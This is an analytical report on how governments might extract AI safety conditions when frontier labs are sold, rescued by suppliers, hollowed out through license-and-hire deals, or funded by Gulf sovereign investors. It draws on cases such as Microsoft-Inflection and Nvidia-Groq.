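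The invented lab shows how small the leverage could be. Suppose the giant values the lab at $9 billion and can buy it for $7 billion, a gain of $2 billion. If it has an even chance of winning in court and a fight would cost $500 million, fighting is worth $500 million on average, so the giant would give up as much as $1.5 billion to settle. If competition remedies cost $1.2 billion of that, only $300 million remains for safety. With a strong failing-firm defense and a 90% chance of winning, the giant would concede at most $700 million, which would not cover the competition remedies.

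These figures assume that the lab survives the lawsuit. If the lab would not survive, the giant gains nothing by fighting and might concede close to the full $2 billion. But officials would then be threatening to let the lab fail, and they may fear that more than the giant does.

An administration could have more influence over a buyer through politics than through the law. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A president who cared about safety could tell a buyer that a promise of testing would be welcome. But the president could also ask for favorable news coverage or a job for a friend, and a promise made this way would be hard to enforce. State attorneys general can bring their own merger cases, and have been doing so more often, but they too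 have to show harm to competition. Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot* reports that states settled their challenge to Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

Governments have obtained broader promises when another law gave them a reason to ask. In 2025, Skydance needed federal approval to take over Paramount's broadcast licenses, and it agreed to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. That same year, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, to accept its conversion into a more conventional company, and they obtained commitments about the nonprofit's control and its safety committee. This is the closest precedent for a safety condition on a change of ownership at a frontier lab, but it rested on charity law and would not apply to most labs, which began as ordinary companies.

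Other countries have more room to weigh public interests when reviewing mergers. Britain lets ministers intervene on listed public-interest grounds, and in 2008 they added the stability of the financial system so that Lloyds could buy HBOS, a failing bank. A government could presumably add AI safety to the list and use it to impose conditions on a deal, rather than to approve one as ministers did in 2008. European Union officials are also revising their merger guidelines and plan to explain how environmental "resilience" can count in a deal's favor, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

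### Is a giant easier to regulate?

A large buyer is easier to regulate than a small lab because it has more to lose and cannot easily move abroad. It can pay a fine or damages award that would bankrupt a small lab, and it already employs compliance staff. Some rules also apply only to companies above a certain size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, so a small lab could become subject to them when a large company buys it.

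Buying the whole company also preserves its contracts. If the lab had promised a public agency early access to its models, the new owner would normally inherit that promise, whereas a buyer of only selected assets could decline to take it on. Many such promises are voluntary, though, and the new owner could end them.

However, a tech giant can walk away because it does not depend on the sale, and it can afford years of litigation and lobbying. The largest companies have also not always fully kept their voluntary promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the safety report until weeks later, and about 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment it had made to governments the year before.

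The two arguments seem compatible, since a giant is easier to hold to existing law but harder to extract a new promise from. The best time for a government to seek a new promise is before the bidding starts. If it adds a condition costing $1 billion after the parties have agreed on a price of $7 billion, the cost comes out of the giant's gain, and the giant will resist. If bidders know about the condition in advance, they will bid less, and the lab's owners and creditors will bear much of the cost.

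### The price of OpenAI or Anthropic

Dozens of companies could buy a lab for $7 billion. The two largest independent labs are another matter.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion (November funding round) | $1.5 trillion (November listing) |
| Chip and data-center commitments | $665 billion to $750 billion | About $900 billion |
| Recent revenue | About $50 billion a year | $33.2 billion in nine months |
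| Suppliers among the investors | Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon | Google, Nvidia, TSMC |

OpenAI's valuation and the lower, July figure for its commitments come from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The higher commitments figure comes from Radar Digital. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's commitments, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports its revenue.

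Nobody could pay these prices in cash. OpenAI's valuation is more than three years of Microsoft's revenue, which is a little over $90 billion a quarter. A buyer would have to pay in its own shares. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June. If it had bought OpenAI with shares at that valuation, OpenAI's shareholders would have owned about 41% of the combined company, based on OpenAI's current valuation. Alphabet, Google's parent, was worth $3 trillion in October 2025 and would have had to give them 29% of the combined company.

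If OpenAI lost 90% of its value, several companies could afford the remaining $125 billion, but the buyer would also inherit its $750 billion in commitments. Spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, those come to nearly $190 billion a year, or about half of Microsoft's revenue. No sensible buyer would take that on without first getting the suppliers to accept less.

A lab's spending commitments to a supplier would disappear if that supplier bought the lab. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, any remaining payments would become transfers within one company. The natural buyers of a very large lab are therefore its suppliers and its competitors, and several companies are both. Their bids would also worry competition authorities most, so the failing-firm defense would matter greatly.

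Anthropic's owners can't simply sell to the highest bidder. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and that a single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. A hostile bidder could buy every publicly traded share and still not control the company. The trustees aren't allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they would gain little from a high price. They could favor a buyer that promised to continue safety work, and might obtain conditions that no official had the power to demand.

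That protection would weaken in a crisis. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. More importantly, if Anthropic could not pay its debts, its creditors could push it into bankruptcy, where a court would have to approve any sale.

### What Microsoft already has

Microsoft has less reason to buy OpenAI than its size and history suggest. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Those payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder and the lab's main cloud provider. Under earlier terms, OpenAI could have cut some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most work.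 Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to cut OpenAI’s “AGI escape hatch”* covered the long dispute over that clause in 2025.

If OpenAI were failing, Microsoft could keep using the models it had licensed while others argued over the company's future. But it would not automatically get the researchers, and its license would lose value quickly if OpenAI stopped training new models. Microsoft might well want to hire the staff, then, and see no need to buy the rest of the company.

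Microsoft's license would also reduce what anyone else would pay for OpenAI. The license is no longer exclusive, so another company could buy OpenAI and use the same technology, but it would share that technology with Microsoft for years. If a government attached safety conditions to the sale, they would bind the buyer but not Microsoft, which could keep running the models it had licensed under whatever rules already applied to it. Officials would need a separate agreement with Microsoft, which would have no obvious reason to sign one.

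### Two Musk deals

Elon Musk was behind the two best-known attempts to combine large labs with other companies, and neither was a rescue. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. His own lab, xAI, backed the bid and might have merged with OpenAI afterward. Sam Altman declined the offer on X (Clark and Metz, 2025, *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*). OpenAI could refuse because SoftBank was discussing an investment of up to $25 billion at the time. A year later, three investors alone committed $110 billion to OpenAI.

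The other deal went through in February 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI for shares worth about $250 billion. xAI was spending far more than it earned, but it had raised $20 billion only weeks before, so it was not about to fail. The sale gave it a parent with better access to money. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed four months later, and its AI division was still losing money in November, Ortutay reports. There is no public sign that the government obtained a safety condition. A lab whose founder controls a richer company may never need to ask the government for help.

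### Who would lose if OpenAI failed?

Companies that would suffer from a lab's failure have the strongest reason to prevent it. In October 2025, The Economist's *Much of AI boom depends on one company* considered who would suffer if OpenAI went bust. Its shareholders would lose their money, but 45 of the 149 investors also backed Anthropic. Its employees would quickly find other jobs. Oracle would suffer badly, because OpenAI had promised to buy $300 billion of computing power from it. Nvidia might be little affected, since other customers were waiting for its chips, and rivals such as Google might gain. The magazine concluded that the risk looked manageable, unless OpenAI failed because the technology had disappointed.

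If that is right, a government has less to fear from a collapse and can hold out for better terms. But OpenAI has grown a lot since then. At the time, it was worth $500 billion and had raised $35 billion in total, while in March 2026 it raised $122 billion in a single round. Other companies also depend on it more. OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop 2026). The exercise also left out what would happen to the model weights.

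### When suppliers come to the rescue

A supplier can save a lab without buying it. Suppose a lab that is about to close owes a cloud company $4 billion, and the company expects to recover 20 cents on the dollar, or $800 million. The company could cancel the debt in return for shares. Considering only the debt, the swap makes sense if the shares are worth more than $800 million.

The cloud company may also want to keep its customer. If the lab has promised to buy another $10 billion of computing, on which the cloud company earns a 30% margin, the lab's closure would cost the cloud company $3 billion in future profit. The cloud company would then accept the swap even if the shares were worthless, provided that the lab could pay its later bills. But if other customers would rent the same chips right away, it would not lose that $3 billion. Suppliers are therefore more likely to rescue a lab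 in a slump, when they have spare capacity, than in a boom.

These debts can be large. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, about a quarter of what Microsoft had booked from OpenAI over the previous year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. This was ordinary trade credit, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was late in paying. No supplier appears to have swapped a major lab's unpaid bills for shares yet.

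Cloud and chip companies already invest heavily in the AI labs they supply. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI and Nvidia $30 billion in February 2026. Dina's *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC signed up early for shares in Anthropic's listing. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of nonvoting stock.

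Rescue by a supplier may be the most awkward kind of private rescue for a government that wants safety conditions. The supplier already knows the lab's finances and can act in days. It may not have to notify anyone, because the filing rules do not cover nonvoting shares and exempt some shares that creditors receive in a genuine debt workout. It can also let bills go unpaid for a few months, which gives the lab an inside option of the kind Muthoo describes.

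A swap cancels the lab's old bills but brings in no cash for wages, so the supplier usually has to keep lending, which is risky. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, lent heavily to young telecom companies in the late 1990s and lost billions when they failed. Microsoft could absorb a $6 billion loss, but a data-center company that had borrowed to build for a single lab might need rescuing itself. The government could then end up bargaining with that company instead.

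## What is left to bargain over after a license-and-hire deal?

A larger company can hire a lab's key staff and license its technology within weeks, usually without a merger filing. The people who would have built the lab's next model then work for a company that needs no public money, and a government that wanted safety conditions has to negotiate with whatever remains of the lab.

### Microsoft and Inflection

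Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The lab trained its own models and offered a free chatbot, Pi, designed as a friendly companion. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, partly from Microsoft, but Pi never found a large audience. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues.

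Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) omits the prices as confidential but describes the parts of the deal in detail:

- **Job offers.** Nearly all of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
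- **A nonexclusive license.** Microsoft paid to use Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of the agreement. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
- **A waiver.** For a further fee, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft for recruiting the staff.
- **Credit.** Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it already provided to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
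- **Temporary help.** Microsoft assigned some of the departed employees to give Inflection technical support for a while.

*FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, reports that about 70 Inflection employees moved to Microsoft, which paid $620 million for the license and $30 million for the waiver. That is roughly $9 million per person, not counting their new salaries. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

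The $620 million license looks expensive for what it contained. Microsoft already had OpenAI's models, and it told the CMA that it needed the license so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued. The CMA doubted that technology in this field keeps its value unless a skilled team continues to develop it. The payment makes more sense as the price of consent from the investors, who had funded a lab that was about to lose almost all its staff.

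Microsoft also told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because it had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. Pi, its users and its trademark stayed with Inflection, which appointed a new chief executive the same day and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on free use of Pi to reduce the load on its chips, and said users could export their conversations. Microsoft had gained access to computing clusters as well as the team and the technology.

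### Google and Character.AI

Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, a chatbot company. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. Google rehired both founders, hired about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, and took a nonexclusive license to its models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a price of about $2.7 billion.

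The deal valued investors' shares at about two and a half times the price in Character.AI's 2023 funding round. Shazeer, who owned a large stake, reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars and became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models.

Most of Character.AI's staff stayed, unlike Inflection's. The company kept an app with millions of users, many of them teenagers, but largely stopped training its own large models and started building on other developers' models. It had become a consumer app business that still had the legal history of a lab. Ruwitch and McKim reported that it later filed for Chapter 11.

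### Who gets paid when the lab has debts

Inflection and Character.AI could pass the money from their deals on to their investors because neither seems to have owed much. A deeply indebted lab would owe much of that money to its lenders. If a technology giant bought the hypothetical lab that owes $6 billion for $7 billion, for example, its owners would keep $1 billion.

Suppose the giant instead pays $2 billion for a license and a waiver, and offers 200 researchers pay packages worth $7.5 million each. It spends $3.5 billion, half the purchase price, and takes on none of the debt. The lab receives only the $2 billion. Its servers and other assets might fetch another $500 million, so its creditors would recover about 42 cents on the dollar and its shareholders would get nothing. If the directors paid the $2 billion to shareholders instead, a bankruptcy court could later try to recover it.

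The researchers' $1.5 billion never passes through the lab, so the creditors have no claim on it. This gives both the giant and the researchers a reason to put more of the money into pay and less into the license. A founder with a big enough package might prefer this deal to a sale even if the deal makes her shares worthless. Other shareholders would object, but they are in a weak position if the researchers can resign.

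Junior employees can lose out even when a lab has no debts. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) argues that investors and selected staff benefit first, while the employees who remain usually miss the payout they would have shared in a normal sale. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) summarizes an American Bar Association panel at which Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School said he expects employment contracts to adapt. Venture investors already have clauses that let them join a sale on the same terms as the founders, and employees could ask for something similar.

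### Why the buyer may not have to notify anyone

The American filing rules apply when a company acquires voting shares, assets, or control of an unincorporated business. Hiring people is none of these, and officials have not generally treated a nonexclusive license as the purchase of an asset, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. The investors do not sell their shares to the buyer either. The buyer pays the lab, and the lab then pays the investors.

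As a result, a company may not have to file and wait when it spends billions on a license and a team, even though a buyer of $134 million in voting shares may have to. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) reports that Nvidia apparently did not file for its 2025 deal with Groq, a chip designer.

Under Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding a filing, and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. That purpose is hard to prove because the companies can offer other reasons for the structure. Laura-Lucia Richter, a Google economist on the bar association panel, said the main reason was speed. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer at Covington & Burling who used to work at the FTC, added that buyers avoid liabilities and lines of business they don't want.

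These are real advantages, but as Quillian himself observed, the deals are fast partly because the companies avoid filing for merger review and waiting for the outcome.

### Not only for companies in trouble

In February 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the antitrust agencies about deals they saw as disguised mergers. Their letter covers most of the major cases (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

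| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | License | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650m | Founders and about 70 staff | Nonexclusive | Pi, its users and a new business plan |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not disclosed | Founders and about 66% of staff | Terms not disclosed | A small company |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7bn | Founders and about 30 staff | Nonexclusive | The app, its users and most staff |
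| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4bn | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | Nonexclusive | A business that Cognition bought that month |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17bn | Founder, president and other staff | Nonexclusive | A much reduced chip company |

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all trained their own models and would have needed far more money to keep up with the leading labs. Adept said so when it announced its deal. None had run out of cash, so "distressed" slightly overstates their condition, but each had a poor chance of reaching the frontier alone.

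Windsurf made a coding assistant and was not primarily a lab. It turned to Google after a planned sale to OpenAI fell through. Cognition, another coding company, quickly bought the product and took on the employees Google had not hired.

Groq was not an AI lab, and it was not in distress. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that a few months before its deal with Nvidia, Groq had raised $750 million at a valuation of about $7 billion and expected $500 million in revenue. Nvidia paid more than twice that valuation. If buyers also use license-and-hire deals for healthy companies, officials cannot infer from such a deal that a lab was failing, and they may not be watching the lab that makes the next one.

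According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when its Groq deal closed and owed another $4.0 billion within a year. It recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset, and it includes the value of a team that already works well together. American accounting rules allow it only when a company has acquired a business, so Nvidia's accountants treated Groq as an acquired business, although the legal documents describe a license. The accounting test differs from the antitrust one, so this doesn't prove a violation, but it weakens the claim that the deal was just a license and some hiring. By late July 2026, Nvidia had paid $2.9 billion more under the deal, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia,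 2026).

### When is hiring a merger?

The test in British law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so a buyer can take one over without buying the company. The CMA's guidance already allowed that a group of employees might be enough, but the CMA had not applied that to this sort of deal before Inflection, according to the law firm Weil.

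Microsoft argued that it had acquired only inputs to a business, and that recruiting people on the open market does not amount to taking over a business. It said that individual employees had chosen to resign and accept its offers, that no offer depended on a minimum number of acceptances, and that some people had gone elsewhere or stayed. It added that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology.

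The CMA considered the parts of the deal together and concluded that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise. It found that the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the license. The team arrived with shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and it continued developing consumer AI at Microsoft. Microsoft could not have assembled such a team by recruiting people who had not worked together. Microsoft made its offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had signed the waiver, so the hiring was less spontaneous than it sounded. Inflection's new staff also needed help from former employees to keep the old systems running.

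This finding is the strongest answer to the claim that license-and-hire deals are beyond the reach of merger law, but it had little practical effect. The CMA cleared the deal without conditions on September 4, 2024, because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Pi had few users, other companies could copy its features, and potential business customers saw nothing special in Inflection's models. The same reasoning would apply to many struggling labs, and it would be easier to justify letting a large company absorb a lab's staff the worse the lab was doing.

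The CMA's power to review the deal also depended on Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Inflection's British revenue was too low to qualify, so the CMA had to show that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some service. It chose visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of that influence. That gave a combined share of 60% to 70%, to which Inflection's Pi contributed less than five points. A buyer without a popular chatbot might have escaped review. In November 2024, Germany's competition authority agreed that the Inflection deal was a merger but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to act.

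### The American response

The senators' letter lists an FTC investigation of Microsoft and Inflection, an informal FTC inquiry into Amazon and Adept, and a Justice Department investigation of Google and Character.AI.

In a television interview on January 16, 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine license-and-hire deals to make sure they were not an attempt to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* reports that Ferguson thought no single rule could define which deals companies must report, but that he raised the possibility of guidance in the coming months. The law firm also reports a speech in which Mark Meador, another FTC commissioner, worried about "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", meaning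 that large companies might hire experts mainly to keep them away from rivals.

Three weeks later, the senators wrote to urge both agencies to block or reverse any deal that broke the law. On March 19, Warren and Blumenthal wrote separately to Nvidia's chief executive, suggesting that the Groq deal might have violated the filing rules. A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig (2026) in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.

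McKee and Alhorr report that the same official has suggested the agencies could count people as "assets" under the filing rules. Quillian thinks this would face serious legal problems, because the Clayton Act declares that human labor is not a commodity. It would also be an odd position for an agency that campaigns for workers' freedom to change jobs.

The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia's deal with Groq became public in September 2026. The department had opened it soon after the deal and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. The department could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia replied that Groq's story showed the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. Stanciuc's *The Justice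 Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) points out that this reply defends the result but does not address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid scrutiny.

At the maximum daily rate, a fine for the period from the deal's announcement to early December would be about $18 million, or roughly 0.1% of the price.

As of early December 2026, no American agency appears to have fined a company over one of these deals or sued to undo one. The investigation does not seem to have deterred Nvidia. In October, a month after news of it broke, the company was discussing another license-and-hire deal, with Reflection AI.

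### How the government loses its turn

A government can match a private offer only if it hears about the offer in time. The CMA's decision cites a letter of intent between Microsoft and Inflection dated March 1, 2024, and a presentation to Microsoft's board dated March 12. The public announcement came on March 19. Even an official who learned of the letter on March 1 would have had only 18 days before the announcement to design a rescue, find the money and agree on conditions.

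The CMA's mergers intelligence staff spotted the deal, since nobody had to notify the agency. Its decision came 169 days after the announcement, partly because the companies' failures to comply with demands for information had paused the review period for about a month. By then the team had been working at Microsoft since the spring.

In the earlier bargaining example, a government could obtain conditions worth up to $5 billion from a lab with a $7 billion private offer. If that offer is a license-and-hire deal that closes before officials hear of it, the government obtains no conditions from the original lab. It can still negotiate with what remains of the company, but if a rescue would leave the owners with $300 million and liquidation would leave them with $100 million, they would accept conditions costing at most $200 million.

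The loss also goes beyond money, because the most valuable conditions, such as outside testing of each new model before release, apply to models the lab has yet to build. Character.AI could have promised to let experts test every frontier model it trained from 2025 onward and given up almost nothing, because Shazeer would be building his next models for Google.

### What the remaining company still owes

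A company that licenses a lab's technology and hires its staff does not normally inherit the lab's promises to public agencies, as an outright buyer would, unless the contract anticipated such a deal. The conditions of an earlier rescue could likewise bind only the lab. A government might rescue a lab in March, secure five years of testing, and find in September that the researchers have gone and the lab has no new models to test.

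A license can also leave two companies holding the same model. After its deal, Inflection announced that it would make its latest model available to other businesses through online access and licensing. Microsoft had rights to the same technology. Protecting the weights from theft would then depend on security at both Microsoft and Inflection, which had just lost nearly all of its staff.

Legal claims don't always stay with the lab. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed her claims against Google to proceed. A company that hires a lab's team to avoid the lab's liabilities may therefore still have to defend itself in court, though a lawsuit over past harm doesn't replace a duty to test future models.

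How long the remaining company lasts varies widely. What was left of Windsurf found a buyer within days. Scale AI, which prepares training data, fared worse after Meta paid more than $14 billion for a 49% stake in June 2025 and hired its chief executive. According to the senators' letter, Scale cut 200 employees within weeks and stopped working with 500 contractors. Google, its biggest customer, left because it no longer wanted to share information with a company so close to Meta. Meta's deal included a large shareholding, so it was not a pure license-and-hire, but the damage came from customers seeing where the talent had gone, which they can do after any of these deals.

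A company in this position still holds users' conversations, runs a product that people may depend on, and keeps a copy of the weights. A government could usefully ask it to protect children, delete old data, secure the model and keep records of past incidents. These conditions are inexpensive to meet, and a weak company that needs money may accept them readily. They would matter a good deal to the users of a chatbot like Pi but would do almost nothing about the risks from more capable models.

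### Could the agencies undo a deal?

Competition authorities can investigate and challenge a deal even if nobody had to report it, according to WilmerHale. Lucy Chambers of Weil said on the bar association panel that the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" to report such deals of any size.

American agencies would have a harder case. Quillian told the panel that the Clayton Act's ban on anticompetitive purchases is hard to apply when a buyer acquires neither shares nor exclusive rights. He also saw difficulties under the other antitrust statutes, because the harm is speculative. Some economic evidence also favors the companies. Stanton cited data showing that employees hired through such deals are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than people the buyer hires directly, which weakens the theory that large companies are hoarding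 talent.

An agency that won a challenge to one of these deals would still have trouble undoing it. The American Action Forum notes that the deals close so fast that an agency would probably have to unwind one after the fact. A court can cancel a license, but it cannot order 70 engineers to return to their old jobs, and many would not go. By then the lab may also have paid its investors and changed its business. If officials act only after the staff move, they may have little left to restore.

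### Do investors need this way out?

Defenders of license-and-hire deals argue that investors fund risky labs because they expect to sell them one day, so blocking too many sales will reduce funding for new labs. The American Action Forum cites research that found startup acquisitions made up 2% of antitrust agencies' challenges from 2011 to 2019 (five deals) and about 15% from 2020 to 2023 (14 deals). Ferguson has blamed the Biden administration's hostility to mergers for driving companies to alternative structures.

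If that were the main cause, the deals should have faded after the administration changed in January 2025. Instead they got bigger, and the Windsurf, Scale and Groq deals all date from after the change. Companies may have kept the habit, or they may have found speed and freedom from liabilities worth having even under friendlier regulators.

It is also unclear whether these deals are good for investors in the long run. Siegel Singh thinks they could damage venture capital, because funds depend on a few enormous successes and a license-and-hire deal can stop a promising company from becoming one. She also expects talented people to avoid startups if founders can leave with the money. Groq's investors would probably disagree, given the price of that deal, but Inflection's investors received no such windfall.

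How much safety conditions would discourage a license-and-hire deal depends on what the government asks for. A modest testing requirement would barely affect a $17 billion transaction, but a demand that delayed the buyer's next model by six months might stop it.

### Staff are free to leave

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers are not the lab's property, and few people would want a government to stop them from changing jobs. Richter argued that license-and-hire deals increase mobility by releasing employees from agreements that might otherwise restrict where they work.

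The CMA's account suggests that the agreement between the companies is one thing left to bargain over. Microsoft negotiated with Inflection's board and shareholders and bought a license and a waiver from them, rather than only advertising jobs. A government could attach conditions to such an agreement and still leave every employee free to resign.

But the buyer can instead hire the researchers one by one without any agreement. It would risk lawsuits over trade secrets and might get a less complete team. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers individually from OpenAI and other labs, with very large pay packages and no license. For Microsoft, the agreement with Inflection was worth at least the $650 million it reportedly paid. If conditions would have cost Microsoft more than the agreement was worth to it, Microsoft could have dropped the agreement and kept making job offers. Inflection's investors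 would then have lost their payout, and the government would have gained no conditions.

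## What changes when Gulf or other state investors supply the money?

A sovereign investor, such as a Gulf state's fund, can keep a lab running intact. The researchers stay, the lab keeps training models, and its earlier promises to public agencies still bind it. But the lab no longer needs its own government's money, and a foreign government now has a stake in it. So far, Gulf funds have invested mostly in AI labs that were growing fast. The closest precedent for what they ask of a company under pressure is what they asked of a British bank in 2008.

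### Who the investors are

Abu Dhabi has the widest spread of investments. Its main vehicle is MGX, which the sovereign fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 launched in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs MGX, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reports that MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments. The firm is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

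Saudi Arabia invests through its Public Investment Fund (PIF) and through Humain, a national AI company. The PIF owns 51% of Humain, and the oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of the other 49% on November 1 (Blake, 2026, *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages more than $580 billion, according to the news service Zawya.

| Investor | State | Labs | Known investments |
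|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | UAE | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Co-led Anthropic's $30bn round and OpenAI's $122bn round, joined xAI's $20bn round |
| Mubadala | UAE | Anthropic | About $500m of shares from the FTX bankruptcy |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | Joined Anthropic's $13bn, $30bn and $65bn rounds and two xAI rounds |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3bn, later converted into SpaceX shares |

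The size of a funding round is a poor guide to how much a Gulf fund invested. Days before Anthropic announced its $30 billion round, MGX was in talks to provide only hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI (Fortune, 2026), but its $3 billion investment was only about 1% of what SpaceX paid for the lab. State money also comes from outside the Gulf. For example, Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round.

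These stakes seem to carry little formal power. Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust together control the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, carry none. At the November 19 closing price of $97.17, MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion, or a little over 1% of the company's value. Its stake is therefore somewhat larger than that, but far too small to direct the lab.

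### How Anthropic came to accept Gulf money

Anthropic at first tried to choose among Gulf states. The crypto exchange FTX bought about 8% of the lab for $500 million in 2021, and after FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to repay customers. Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge buyers and told the bankers handling the sale that they would not accept Saudi money. Executives cited national security, according to Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report. The founders did not plan to object to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

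A Mubadala company was the largest buyer in the first sale, in March 2024, taking about $500 million of the $884 million of shares on offer. The trading firm Jane Street was another large buyer. About two months later, FTX's estate sold its last 15 million shares for $452 million, and the venture fund G Squared bought nearly a third of them, according to Bitcoinist. FTX's customers received about $1.3 billion from the two sales.

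As far as has been reported, the founders, not an official, barred Saudi money. This worked because they had a contractual right and cared enough to use it. A government could not count on founders to do the same at a lab that was running out of money, because they might prefer a Saudi investor to losing the company.

Anthropic was growing quickly when it changed its mind about seeking Gulf investment. On July 20, 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He conceded that the investments would enrich "dictators", but thought it was hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*).

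WIRED, which obtained the memo, reported that Amodei's main worry about leverage was that an investor who might join the next round has some soft power, because the lab has a reason to keep it happy. His answer was to seek purely financial investment and refuse if the investors asked for more. He still opposed building very large AI data centers in the region.

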